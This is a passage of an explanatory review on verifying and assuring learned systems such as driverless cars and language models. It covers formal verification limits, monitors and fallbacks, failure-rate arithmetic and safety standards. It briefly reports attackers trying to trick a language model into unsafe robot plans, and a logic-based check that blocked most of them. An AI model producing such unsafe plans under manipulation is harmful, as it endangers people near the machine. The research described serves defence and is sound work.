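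Perception is as much of an obstacle here as it is for proofs about neural networks. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) says that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives an example when discussing research on turning learned knowledge into verified code: a physicist who has discovered how to steer a rocket can usually write the method as a program, but cannot write down how they recognise their mother.

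*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) raises a theoretical objection. It argues that any fixed verifier, however much computing power it has, will be unable to certify some sufficiently complex behaviours that comply with the rules. The complexity of a behaviour here is the length of the shortest program that would produce it. This limit does not make the verifier's approvals wrong, so a system could still refuse every action that it cannot prove safe, provided that refusing is itself safe.

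Since 2024, progress has come mostly on narrower problems. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites work by Ravichandran and colleagues, who check a language model's plans for a robot against safety rules written in temporal logic. When attackers tried to trick the model into dangerous behaviour, the check reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from over 92% to below 3%, though even 1% would be far too much for a machine that could kill someone. The same review describes a case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but it was unclear whether the models correctly expressed what was intended.

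Other researchers have relaxed the goal or changed the model. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) aims to prove that the remaining risk is below a threshold, without ruling out every failure, but lists the rarity of dangerous events among its main obstacles. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that systems learn world models in a form that computers can analyse, and points to methods that measure how far such a model departs from what it represents. Those measurements would be useful because a proof based on an inaccurate world model may not hold for the real system. However, they would cover only situations the system had sampled, which leaves out most edge cases.

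In the near term, guaranteed safe AI looks more promising for software than for driving on streets. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) predicts that AI coding agents will make formal verification practical for much more of the computer infrastructure around AI systems. That infrastructure interacts mostly with other software, which engineers can describe exactly.

### Is learning really the problem?

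Many problems blamed on AI would remain even if engineers replaced a driverless car's neural networks with handwritten rules, because safe behaviour in an open world is hard to specify either way. Nolte and colleagues therefore recommend defining the operating domain, the required behaviour and an acceptable level of risk before choosing the technology.

Waymo's freeway failures include both kinds of problem. In the case behind the June 2026 recall, the requirements left out police holding back traffic, which could have happened with any software. At Burlingame, Waymo had the right requirement, but its software did not reliably meet it. If the software had used handwritten rules, an engineer could at least have looked for the faulty line.

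In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2023) favour a hybrid in which learned perception builds a model of the surroundings and engineers explicitly design the decision-making that acts on it. They think conventional engineering cannot cope with the complexity of an autonomous system, and that purely learned systems are not trustworthy enough. Farrell and colleagues describe the same trade-off, noting that rule-based decisions are easier to verify but learning usually scales better.

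Unlike Bloomfield and Rushby, Sifakis and Harel hold that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate the complete system, even if engineers understand some of its parts very well. If they are right, no one can currently demonstrate an extremely low failure rate for a car in city traffic. Developers would have to accept a higher rate or narrow the operating domain.

### The failure rate and the fallback

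A simple calculation shows when specification matters most. Suppose that a learned component, left alone, would cause r accidents per hour. A monitor misses a fraction m of these cases, and a fraction f of its interventions end in an accident anyway. If both fractions are small, the accident rate is about

r × (m + f)

For a component that would cause one accident every 1,000 hours, the results might be:

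| Cases the monitor misses | Interventions that fail | Accidents per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | None | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in a million | None | 10⁻⁹ |
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |

Engineers would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses no more than one case in 10,000. That is feasible, even if the monitor contains a neural network. Showing that it misses no more than one in a million would take about three million trials, each a realistic near-accident. At that level, engineers would have to rely much more on understanding the monitor, which means giving it a task they can specify.

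The last row supports Bloomfield and Rushby's argument less well, because even a perfect monitor cannot make the system safer than its fallback. A car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind. If that happens in one stop out of 1,000, the only way to reach 10⁻⁹ is to make the learned component 1,000 times better. This is one reason both approaches are necessary, as Bloomfield and Rushby accept.

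A drone over empty fields can land almost anywhere, so a specified boundary and a reliable way to land may be all it needs. A robotaxi can usually stop safely, but not in front of a fire engine or on a railway crossing. An aircraft in flight has to keep flying. If its pilots or a conventional autopilot can take over from a learned component in time, they are the fallback. Otherwise the component has to meet the aviation target by itself, and there is no known way to show that a large neural network meets it.

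### What rules and standards require

Regulators and standards bodies have acted while this debate continues. UL 4600, an American standard for products that operate without human supervision, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. It does not prescribe a particular technology or number of test miles. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements of whether the argument's claims remain true in service. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should stay at least a metre away from pedestrians. Frequent breaches would be a warning before anyone was hurt.

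In its guidance on machine learning, Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, asks developers to define the operating domain, set requirements for the data and document the training. EASA accepts that developers may be unable to explain a network fully, and lets them address the remaining risk in other ways, such as monitoring. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not yet those that act without human oversight.

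UN vehicle rules show how the approach changes as the task grows. Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021 for automated lane keeping, states exactly when a car must avoid a slower vehicle that cuts in. If the car is closing at v metres per second, it must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The limit allows 0.35 seconds to react, followed by braking at 6 m/s², which comes to about 1.2 seconds at a closing speed of 10 m/s. The UN's draft regulation for automated driving in general requires a safety case and driving at least as safe as that of a competent and careful human, rather than a formula like this for every manoeuvre.

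| Document | What developers must define | How they show safety | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Operating domain, hazards and safety claims | A safety case, independent assessment and monitoring in service | Third edition, 2023; voluntary |
| ISO 21448 | Intended function and acceptable remaining risk | Analysis of known hazards, statistical evidence about unknown ones | Published in 2022; voluntary |
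| EASA guidance | Operating domain, function and data requirements | Evidence about data, training and tests, with other measures for remaining risk | Second issue, 2024; consultation on formal rules began in November 2025 |
| UN draft regulation | Operating domain, safety case and safety management | Audits, track and road tests, and reports from service | A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 for a vote in June |

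New UN vehicle regulations normally take effect at least six months after adoption, so the general driving regulation could not bind manufacturers before about the start of 2027.

All four documents require developers to write down what the system is for, where it may operate and what could go wrong. They don't require a complete set of rules for its behaviour, but a good track record isn't enough on its own to meet their requirements. This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves much to the assessor's judgement, so two competent assessors could read the same safety case for a learned driver and disagree about whether the evidence is enough.

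### General-purpose language models

Bloomfield and Rushby extend their argument to large language models, where acceptable behaviour is harder to state. Hazards depend on how a model is used, and the developer of a general-purpose model does not know all its uses. For example, a model asked to rewrite an essay may be helping someone write in a second language or helping a student cheat. The text can be the same in both cases, so no rule about the text alone can distinguish them.

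The problem is easier when the model is part of a product with a definite purpose. A medical adviser does not need to discuss chemical weapons, so its designers can block the subject. Other programs can check some kinds of output, such as a proof or a delivery schedule, however the model produced it. To look for bias in loan decisions, designers can run the same application several times, changing only the applicant's race or sex, and compare the answers. But Bloomfield and Rushby say that correctness is hard to specify for much office work, such as research or correspondence, and that people judge it by "I know it when I see it".

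Developers also train models to follow written principles. Bloomfield and Rushby find this "rather effective", but they do not count it as assurance because the safeguard depends on the same understanding of the situation as the behaviour it is meant to control, so it will probably fail if the model misreads a request. They want developers to provide connections for external checks, preferably using different software.

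They also claim that language models have no real model of the world, which many researchers dispute. Their argument does not depend on this claim, because even if a language model has a very good internal representation of the world, engineers cannot yet inspect that representation thoroughly enough to rely on it.

It also matters whether there is a fallback. A person can discard a bad draft, although people who supervise automation tend to trust it too much or ignore it. An AI agent that books travel or operates a computer may do something irreversible. Where failures are tolerable, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend resilience, which means noticing harm early and recovering from it. They add that resilience does not directly apply when the harm would be irreversible. They ask for the highest level of assurance for such uses, and argue that the usual method of having testers try to provoke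 bad behaviour falls far short of it.
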